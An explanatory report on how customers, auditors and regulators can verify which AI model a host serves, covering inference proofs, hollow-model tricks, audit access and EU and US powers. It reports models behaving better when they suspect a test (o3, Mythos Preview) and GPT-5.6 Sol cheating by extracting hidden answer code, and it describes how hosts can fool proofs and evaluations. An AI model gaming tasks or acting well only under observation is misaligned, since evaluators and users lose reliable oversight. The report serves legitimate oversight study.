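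Sable doesn't suit closed models, because each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. The clinic would take six years to collect that many, but a host with many customers could issue that many in a day. Sable is meant for open-weight models, where the clinic might otherwise have to run its own copy to check the host.

FlashProve hides the weights but by default proves less about each answer. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, a standard FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model considers most likely to come next in a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser rule. The owner can use one commitment for at most 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million texts at 24 per batch. Customers would then need evidence that the next commitment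 covers the same weights.

### Proofs need whole numbers

A proof needs one exact result, but language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding differs slightly between machines. Designers therefore replace the model with a version that uses only integers and fixed rounding rules, and the host's proof applies to that version.

The integer version is a slightly different model. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The loss on practical tests was smaller, with integer versions of two Qwen3 models scoring within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad set of exam questions.

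The host can serve the integer version to its customers, so that the proof covers the model they use. If it serves the original but proves the integer version, honest answers will sometimes fail the check. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, an honest host that answered with the original would fail at least one of 20 single-token checks about three times in four. The clinic would then again have to allow for false alarms, which a proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

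Song points out that the customer also learns a little about the secret model each time an answer can't be proved, because whether a proof is possible depends on numbers inside the model.

### Proving a random sample afterwards

A host can avoid most of the extra computation by answering at full speed and proving only the answers that the customer later picks, as in the audits Gong and colleagues describe. The commitment and the seed already determine what each answer should have been, so the host can wait for an audit request before repeating the calculation and building the proof.

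If 5% of the clinic's summaries came from a cheaper model, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, and the host could not produce a valid proof for it. At Solberg's price, the 60 proofs would cost about $4. The statistical comparison described earlier would need 100,000 answers to detect the same 5%. For this to work, the clinic has to choose the sample after receiving the answers and count a missing proof as a failure. The host should also sign its answers so that it can't later deny having sent one.

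Some researchers prove only random parts of each answer's calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals those along a random path through the model. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. But the host must also reveal the weights along the path, so each audit exposes a small part of the secret model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers and reports tests on models up to Llama-2-70B, with only one run at that size.

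Song tries to keep the weights hidden and let the host serve its ordinary floating-point model. The host records intermediate values while it answers, commits to them, and later proves a random sample of blocks from the calculation. The proof checks each block using that block's own recorded inputs, so rounding differences don't build up from layer to layer and only a small tolerance is needed. The chance of catching an incorrect calculation depends on the number of samples in the same way as in AFTUNE's spot checks.

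This system needs many samples because a dishonest host can keep trying. A hash of the recorded values determines which blocks the host must prove, so the host could change an unimportant detail and recompute the hash until the sample missed the bad blocks. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and aims to keep the host's overall chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, so each attempt may succeed with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. If half the work is wrong, each sample halves the host's chances, so this takes about 105 samples. The system draws 105 from each of three pools, or 315 in total.

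With these settings, a host that gets just under half of the work wrong on every answer can still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Song argues that common ways of cheating get well over the default threshold of the work wrong. Substituting a cheaper model makes every block wrong, and quantizing all the matrix multiplications made 68% of the work wrong in Song's tests. The check would therefore catch the 8-bit copies that most statistical tests missed. The prototype is slow, though. With 153 samples, it took 450 seconds on a GPU to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

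### How a small model can pass as a large one

In July 2026 Gong and colleagues showed that a host could meet every condition of the four-step protocol and still do much less work than customers expect. The host proves that some weights exist which match the commitment and produce the answer, but the owner chose those weights in secret, and they don't have to be useful to pass.

A layer in a typical language model adds its result to its input:

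h′ = h + F(h).

If all the weights in F are zero, F(h) is zero and the layer changes nothing. An owner with a six-layer model can therefore add six empty layers, commit to all twelve and advertise a twelve-layer model. The host runs only the six real layers to answer customers. During an audit, it fills in zeros for the other six, and every equation in the declared model holds. The owner can also make a model look wider, without changing its answer to any prompt, by keeping two copies of each internal value and arranging the weights so that the copies never mix.

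Gong and colleagues call the result a *hollow* model. They disguised a small model with six layers and a width of 512 as one with twelve layers and a width of 1,024. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to write the answer, but the proofs took the same time for both models.

How much a host gains overall therefore depends on how often it has to prove its answers. Suppose a proof takes 50 times as long as an honest answer. Using a hollow model would then cut total computing by only about 1% for a host that proved every answer, but by about 45% for one that proved one answer in 100. Either host would also avoid having to train a large model.

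The result doesn't apply to models with public weights, because customers can inspect those weights or compare them with a known release. An older method of encoding each word's position in the text also prevents one part of the attack, the widening, but not the empty layers. Gong and colleagues accept that other audits may still expose a host that greatly exaggerates its model's size, since the answers would be poor for a model that large. They did not measure how well such audits work, and their own tests used a very small model.

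Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, doubted that a host would have much motive to exaggerate a model's size. They wrote that users care about the quality of the answers, that a large exaggeration may be noticeable, and that a small one may not save much money. The objection is reasonable for the clinic, which chose its model by a safety score. If the owner measured that score on the hollow model, the clinic gets the model it wanted. But a customer whose price or contract depends on the number of parameters would be worse off.

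Gong and colleagues consider several remedies. The owner could prove that its weight matrices aren't all zeros, but it would need an extra proof for every matrix, and a determined owner could choose non-zero weights that still do nothing useful. Ruling out every such trick may be impossible. An auditor could instead send unusually hard prompts, or have the host switch off parts of the model and see whether the answers get worse, since switching off an empty layer would change nothing. These tests make cheating riskier but can't rule it out.

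Gong and colleagues also suggest TEEs. If the attested software runs every declared layer, the machine has to multiply all the zeros too, so the host saves no computation. But the answers would still be those of the small model, so a customer who cares about quality needs separate evidence of it.

### Proving a test score

An owner can also prove how a secret model performs on a fixed test. Suppose the test has n questions x₁ to xₙ with correct answers a₁ to aₙ. The owner proves that some weights W exist for which

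Com(W) = C and (1/n) Σ 1[f_A(W, xᵢ) = aᵢ] = v.

The bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so v is the model's accuracy. To prove fairness, the owner can compute v separately for two groups and prove that the difference is below a limit. The clinic might ask for evidence that the model's error rates for letters about women and men differ by no more than two percentage points.

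*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) proves a claimed value of this kind for committed weights on fixed evaluation texts. The auditor sees the architecture, the training objective, the texts, the commitment and the claimed value, but not the weights or the model's intermediate values. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the calculation, and the proof's size and checking time grow more slowly than the calculation does. The system can also compare two versions of a model, for example to show that further training improved the result. Speed matters less here than for ordinary answers, because the owner needs only one proof for each version of the model and can give it to every customer.

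A proved score has the same weaknesses as one from a TEE audit. The remedy is also the same, which is to have someone other than the owner choose the questions after the owner has published its commitment. A proof also needs a scoring rule that a computer can apply. It can cover multiple-choice questions directly, but grading the clinic's summaries would require it to include the work of a second model acting as judge, or to accept grades from people.

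It is harder still to prove that the owner trained its model on no patient records, because the owner would have to prove how the model was trained. *Toward Web 4.0* describes Kaizen, a system that produces 1.63 MB proofs that a neural network was trained correctly. This looks too expensive for a leading language model for now, because even at Sable's overhead, proving the training would cost dozens of times as much as the training run. The owner would also have to show that its committed data contained no patient records.

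### Same model, correct computation, good model

Sellers could call a model "verified" on the basis of any of these proofs, but the proofs support three different guarantees. A customer with only one or two of those guarantees can still get a bad deal.

| Guarantee | Evidence | How the clinic could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the one the owner committed to | Each proof uses the commitment named in the contract | The committed model was poor or hollow from the start |
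| The host computed the answer correctly | A proof that covers every token | The host proves each answer correctly, but changes the commitment from month to month |
| The model is good at the task | A test score tied to a commitment | The host answers letters with other weights |

As with a TEE audit, the clinic can connect its contract, the test score and the answers by itself. It checks that the commitment in the contract also appears in the proof of the test score and the proofs of the answers.

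The clinic should also ask which parts of an answer a proof covers. Sable covers every token the model wrote, the random choices between tokens, and the rule for when to stop. Solberg reports that FlashProve doesn't check the random choices and accepts a reply as valid even if the host has cut it short. A patient summary could therefore pass FlashProve's check after the host had cut off the last paragraph, which gave the new dosage.

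A customer may find it hard to buy such proofs. Gong and colleagues knew of no company that sold zero-knowledge proofs with live answers from a language model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes Anthropic's November release as a prototype. Anyone who holds a model's weights can now run the software on that model, but for a closed model, the clinic still needs the host to run the software.

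## Auditing a model with the owner's consent

A proof can show that an answer came from a secret file, but it doesn't reveal to the clinic whether the owner trained the model on patient records, or whether the model handles real letters as carefully as it handled those in the safety test. Answering these questions requires looking inside the model or the company. An outside auditor bound by confidentiality can do this and then publish conclusions that customers couldn't reach themselves. But as long as the audit is voluntary, the owner decides how much the auditor sees.

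### What each claim requires

It makes sense to start from the claim being checked and work out the least access that would settle it. Counting refusals doesn't require the weights, for example, but finding out what went into the training data requires more than the model's answers. The table lists the least access needed for six claims a customer might care about. *Raw reasoning* is the model's full reasoning rather than the summary that customers may see. *Activations* are the numbers the model calculates internally as it produces each token.

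| Claim | Access the auditor needs | Why less won't do |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes a stated safety test | Outputs, with generous usage limits | Low limits leave too few answers to judge |
| It didn't pass because it recognised the test | Raw reasoning that the auditor can edit, and activations | A model can notice a test without mentioning it |
| It lacks a dangerous skill, such as writing working cyberattacks | A version with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it | Refusals can hide what the model is able to do |
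| It has the advertised size and precision | Weights and architecture | A hollow model can pass a zero-knowledge proof |
| The owner trained it on no patient records | Training data, training logs and staff interviews | Neither answers nor weights show everything that went in |
| The company followed its own safety rules before release | Decision records, incident reports and staff interviews | The model holds no record of how people decided |

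Evaluators usually describe access by depth. With black-box access, they see only outputs. Grey-box access adds part of the model's workings, such as raw reasoning, log probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers the weights and everything the model computes from them. To check the last two claims in the table, an auditor needs what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, source code, logs and company documents. An auditor could not learn from the weights alone, for example, why the company released the model when it did.

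### Why outputs aren't enough

Stephen Casper and colleagues made an early case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert summarise the argument in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Testers can try only a small share of possible inputs, their choice of inputs biases the result, and without knowing how the model works, they may explain its behaviour wrongly.

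Since then, models have become better at noticing when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its safety score is a poor guide to how it will handle the clinic's letters. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a joint post with the auditing institute AVERI, reports an experiment on this from a project with OpenAI. When the researchers removed passages of reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 model speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into other reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

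The two changes are consistent with each other, which is good evidence that o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test. An ordinary customer couldn't repeat the experiment, because owners now hide the reasoning.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is harder to find when the model never puts it into words. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions, then had a language model look for descriptions such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". Excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns (single replies within a test conversation). The signs were only in the activations in 6.5% of turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Someone who read all of the model's text would therefore have noticed about one case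 in seven.

These figures are uncertain because another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous and a second detection method agreed only weakly with the first. But the tool flagged only seven of about 2,700 turns from coding work inside Anthropic, so it doesn't seem to detect tests indiscriminately.

Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affected the model's behavior. In an earlier version of the model, it suppressed the activations associated with being tested and reran the safety tests. The model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. That goes further than Anthropic's evidence, which suggests a modest effect in this model. But Anthropic needed access to the activations to learn this,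 and a tester who saw only outputs could not have known how large the effect was. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that rates of awareness were still significant in Mythos 5, and that the model didn't always express it.

Final scores can also mislead simply because the model cheats. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted such runs as successes, as anyone who saw only the scores would have done, Sol's time horizon came out above 270 hours. When it counted them as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours. METR considered neither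 figure robust.

### What owners risk by opening up

Owners have reason to hesitate before sharing weights with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite this case in a report for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They drew on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the work.

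Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of risk. An attacker could steal the model, learn enough about its training to rebuild it, tamper with it, or find ways around its safeguards. Someone could expose secrets by accident, someone unauthorized could get an auditor's login details, and access could continue after the audit ends. They rate how much each type of access adds to each risk. The report's summary lists six types of access, but the finished matrix has eight rows, from sending prompts to reaching the servers. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access.

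An auditor needs to read a model's internals to look for unspoken test awareness or empty layers. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft from this access as high, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. They also rate the risk of accidental exposure as high, for instance through badly configured cloud storage. They rate the risks of model rebuilding, safety bypass and stolen login details as medium.

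To prevent theft of the weights, the owner would provide a protected environment, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE), from which nobody can export them. The owner and the auditor would share procedural work such as limiting access to what the audit needs, logging sessions and screening staff. They would also agree by contract to protect the owner's intellectual property and destroy data after the audit.

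An export limit can be very effective against theft of the whole file. Suppose the auditor works on the owner's machines and may take out only 10 megabytes of results a day. Copying the clinic's 140-gigabyte model would then take 14,000 days, or about 38 years. The limit does much less to protect a training method, which might fit on a few pages. An auditor who reads the owner's research notes may therefore be a greater risk than one who runs calculations on the weights.

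Hurel and colleagues make a convincing case that these attacks are possible, but they can't say how often the attacks happen. They describe some of the threats as hypothetical and call their ratings indicative, and their examples don't necessarily come from audits. Sending prompts, which every customer can do, also carries a medium risk of theft because of distillation. Letting an auditor send prompts adds little to that risk if the owner already sells access to the public.

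The controls can weaken the audit. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the owner and nearly all the others to both sides, so the owner runs the environment in which the auditor works. If the owner also reviews the session logs, it sees the auditor's questions. Brundage and colleagues want the environment to stop the owner from observing or influencing the tests, so that the owner can't prepare its models for them. A neutral company could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach, but both sides would have to trust that company.

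### Four levels of assurance

A customer reading an audit report needs to know how much of it relies on unverified claims by the owner. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies, ranging from the lowest, where the auditor largely believes what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive them.

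| Level | Access | Time | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions, raw reasoning, filters that the auditor can switch off, a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, interviews in several departments | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
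| AAL-3, high | All weights and training data, and the right to examine any system or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

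The costs are loose estimates. No single clinic could pay them, but one report could serve every customer of a model.

An AAL-2 auditor checks whether the model it examined is the one the company serves. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this with statistical signatures, much like the tests that users run on an API. This check is important for the clinic because an AAL-1 report could be accurate but describe a model that never processes the clinic's letters. The auditor could partly address this with little effort by recording a hash of the audited weights, as in an attestable audit.

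In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AAL-1 was the peak of current practice. Most evaluators had only the access any customer has. Even the deeper trials had relied at most on API tests, some internal documents, raw reasoning, model versions with fewer refusals, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and funders invested heavily.

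METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol still looks like AAL-1. OpenAI provided API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, along with raw reasoning and written answers to questions about its practices. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since a company that catches and reports cheating would probably also notice something worse. It would worry more if a future model seemed much better behaved, because training might have taught the model to escape detection. To tell whether the behavior had really improved, METR wrote, an evaluator needs deep access to the company's internal systems, which traditional testing before release doesn't provide.

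Some audits now examine the company's evidence as well as its model. In early 2026 METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Anthropic later sent a revised version, and METR published a review of each, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from automating AI research. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's internal tests and monitoring, so METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on material readers couldn't see.

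These reviews can expose weak reasoning and unjustified redactions. They are less likely to expose a record that the company never handed over.

### How the owner's choices shape an audit

An owner that volunteers for an audit also chooses the auditor, who usually hopes to test the next model too. Brundage and colleagues warn that this pressures auditors to avoid findings that could end their access. Payment can add to the pressure. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

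METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access to models and free use of them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights that anyone can test without permission.

An accurate report can be misleading because the owner chooses what it covers. Brundage and colleagues describe a company whose best-known model is well controlled but which runs a riskier one internally. The same weights can also behave differently behind other filters or when connected to tools, and a company with a secure public API may store its weights carelessly. The report would also mislead the clinic if the auditor had examined the owner's most expensive model and the clinic was paying for a cheaper one with the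 same family name.

Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, report that testing periods rarely exceed a few weeks and sometimes last only days. If the owner also sets low usage limits, the auditor may not have time to ask every question. Companies often refuse to rule out training on the auditor's questions, and doing so could make the same test unreliable for the next model.

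Like users, auditors can't always be sure which model they are testing, even when the company cooperates. Brundage and colleagues note that a model may be updated in the middle of an evaluation, which invalidates earlier results, and that busy hosts may switch to quantized or weaker models without telling anyone.

Finally, the owner may control what the public learns. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

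METR used a similar process for a wider study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the use of non-public evidence.

Companies have a fair reason to check for trade secrets before publication, and METR calls such reviews reasonable. But a veto limits how far readers can trust a report even if the owner never uses it, because they cannot tell whether the owner removed bad findings or there were none. METR's disclosure of the terms helps readers judge how much the owner could have removed.

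### Terms that would make voluntary audits stronger

Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever a company's own staff used to test a model, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Anthropic, for example, would have to let evaluators suppress a model's awareness of being tested. It could do this without handing over the weights, by running the model for the evaluators and letting them turn the suppression on or off.

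This rule avoids a long argument over what counts as "adequate" access, and the company has already built the tools. But outsiders may not know what the internal testers used, and a company that tests its own models poorly would have to give outsiders very little access. Evaluators would also have to trust that a switch does what the company says. Apollo Research has an interest in the proposal, since it tests models for these companies, but the o3 and Mythos Preview results support its main point. For tests of deception, Apollo also wants a fixed minimum of raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards.

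Brundage and colleagues concentrate on keeping auditors independent. They recommend standard contracts, so that a company can't choose the auditor with the easiest terms, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. Insurers or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead of the company under review. A separate body could inspect the auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from careless ones. A wider choice of auditors would also help, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist evaluators employ only a few hundred people in total.

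They also propose that audit reports expire. A report would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, such as a particular model version and set of filters, and would lapse automatically if those changed. The clinic could ask for a similar term in its contract, giving it the right to leave if the model version changes without a new audit.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. This discourages refusal without making access compulsory, but how much a refusal hurts the company depends on its customers. A hospital group can reject a model because its owner kept the auditors out, but only if another model does the job as well.

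## What governments can require when an owner refuses

A government can order an owner to give model access to people the owner would otherwise turn away. The European Union has the broadest such power, which extends to the weights. The US federal government relies mostly on promises from AI companies and on an older power to demand evidence from businesses that may have deceived their customers.

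### How an EU evaluation would proceed

Under the EU's AI Act, the *provider* of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it and offers it in the EU, usually the owner. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers. Suppose the Office suspects that the owner of the clinic's model has given customers false information about the model's size and training data.

An official would first ask the owner for documents under Article 91 of the Act. If these aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation either to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of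 independent scientists.

The first ground covers only breaches of the Act, and not every broken promise to a customer is one. If the owner secretly served the clinic a cheaper model, the AI Office would have to connect this to a duty in the Act, such as the duty to give business customers accurate documentation.

Before making a formal request, the AI Office may, but need not, invite the owner to a "structured dialogue" about its internal testing and safeguards. The owner has good reason to cooperate, since it may be able to answer the Office's questions without handing anything over.

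The formal request has to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission can ask for:

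- access through an API
- internal access, up to and beyond what the company's own employees have
- the source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model.

An evaluator with this access could look for empty layers or suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Training data isn't on the list, but employee-level access could include it, and Article 91 covers documents about the data.

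The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the service, so an owner can't hold up the work with low usage limits. It can make the owner switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators asked. Voluntary auditors have had to negotiate for both. But the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights just to count how often a model refuses requests.

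The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through ordinary procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with one, going back at least 12 months. The owner can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

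If the owner refuses access, the Commission can open proceedings under Article 101 of the Act. It sends the owner its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It can then fine the owner up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to an owner that supplies false or misleading information. The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if the case is urgent, involves a risk of serious damage, and there is initial evidence of a breach.

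The Commission doesn't appear to have used these powers publicly yet. They are only a few months old, and the Commission could hold a dialogue or request access without announcing it. Owners and officials may disagree about what counts as "appropriate" access, and no court has ruled on the question.

### How the EU protects what it collects

Outside experts must agree to keep the owner's information confidential and maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect the owner's secrets.

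More people may see confidential documents once proceedings begin. A company accused of a breach is entitled to see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file unredacted, but they may not pass the contents on, even to their client. For three years after the investigation, they have to tell the Commission if they take a job with the accused company or one of its competitors.

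This also matters to companies that supply evidence. If an API gateway gave the Commission its routing records as evidence against the owner, the owner's outside lawyers could probably read them. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from these lawyers too.

The Commission can require an owner to justify its confidentiality claims document by document, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the owner doesn't. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but the owner first has a week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission has to give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing, which leaves the owner a little time to go to court.

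### What an EU business customer is owed

Under Article 53 of the Act, providers must give documentation to businesses that build AI systems with their models. It must at least cover the model's architecture, number of parameters, maximum input length, and the type and origin of its training data. It should also explain the model's capabilities and limits in enough detail for those businesses to meet their own legal duties.

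The clinic would qualify for the documentation if it built its own summarising tool with the model. If it bought a finished tool, the owner would owe the documentation to the tool's maker, and the clinic would have to ask the maker for it. Providers of free open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The duty also lets owners protect trade secrets. The Act sets a minimum, so an owner could hardly withhold all documentation, but the owner could describe its training data as "public web pages and licensed text" and claim that anything more specific is confidential. The clinic would learn very little from this about patient records. Even complete documentation describes the model in general and doesn't show which model answered on a given day.

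A business that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office about a breach. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the business before dropping them. The business has no right to examine the model.

The Act gives deeper access to the independent assessors who approve certain high-risk AI systems. They can examine the data used to train and test a system, and ask for the trained model if other ways of checking have failed. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Many high-risk systems won't need an outside assessor, and a tool that only summarises letters may not count as high-risk.

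### What the White House accord promises auditors

In September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that it mentions future laws only vaguely.

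The companies later set dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but set no date for the auditors to finish.

The published terms don't promise auditors any particular access. Auditors are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, but the company could give them the weights and staff interviews or only written policies. Desai (2026), in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions,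 so two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

Anthropic has promised more than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This resembles the access the EU can demand, except that Anthropic can withdraw it. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether such an arrangement will lead to meaningful oversight.

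To make these arrangements credible, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use several evaluators and let them control what they publish. It says evaluators should disclose the access they had and shouldn't do other significant business with the company. The last condition may be hard to meet. Anthropic also lists the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two companies announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025.

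### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can investigate an AI company without an AI-specific law. It uses *civil investigative demands*, which news reports often call subpoenas. According to FTC guidance, these can require documents, testimony, physical items, written reports and answers to questions.

Written answers could be especially useful for checking a model. An ordinary subpoena covers existing documents and testimony (FTC, 2025), but the host may never have recorded which file it used to answer the clinic's requests in March. The FTC could use a civil investigative demand to make the host work this out from its logs and answer in writing.

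Under the U.S. Code (2011), the FTC can issue a demand if it has "reason to believe" that the recipient may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice; it doesn't have to prove wrongdoing first. A failed statistical test from the clinic might help provide that reason, although the clinic couldn't make the FTC act on it. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court for an order, and a company that defies the order can be held in contempt.

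In October 2026 the FTC used this power to demand documents from Anthropic and OpenAI (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026; CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's report (*FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

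The investigation appears to be about safety incidents rather than model substitution. But the request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC could pursue a company over a false claim about a model by comparing what the company told customers with its internal records.

A claim is deceptive under US law if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, which would help in a substitution case, where intent is hard to prove. It also expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before advertising them. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing had put it at 53% on general text. The same approach could work against a host that advertised an unquantized model and ran an 8-bit copy, or an owner that falsely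 said it had used no patient records.

Deception law could make the White House accord partly enforceable. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its safeguards, but the auditor saw almost nothing, the FTC could argue that the statement misled customers.

The FTC has weaker remedies than the Commission. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also made it harder for the agency to win refunds for customers. The clinic might therefore help stop a false advertisement without getting its money back.

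### State laws and the Illinois audits

Illinois is the only US state that requires outside audits of leading AI companies. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. From 2028, companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year.

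The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the law. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

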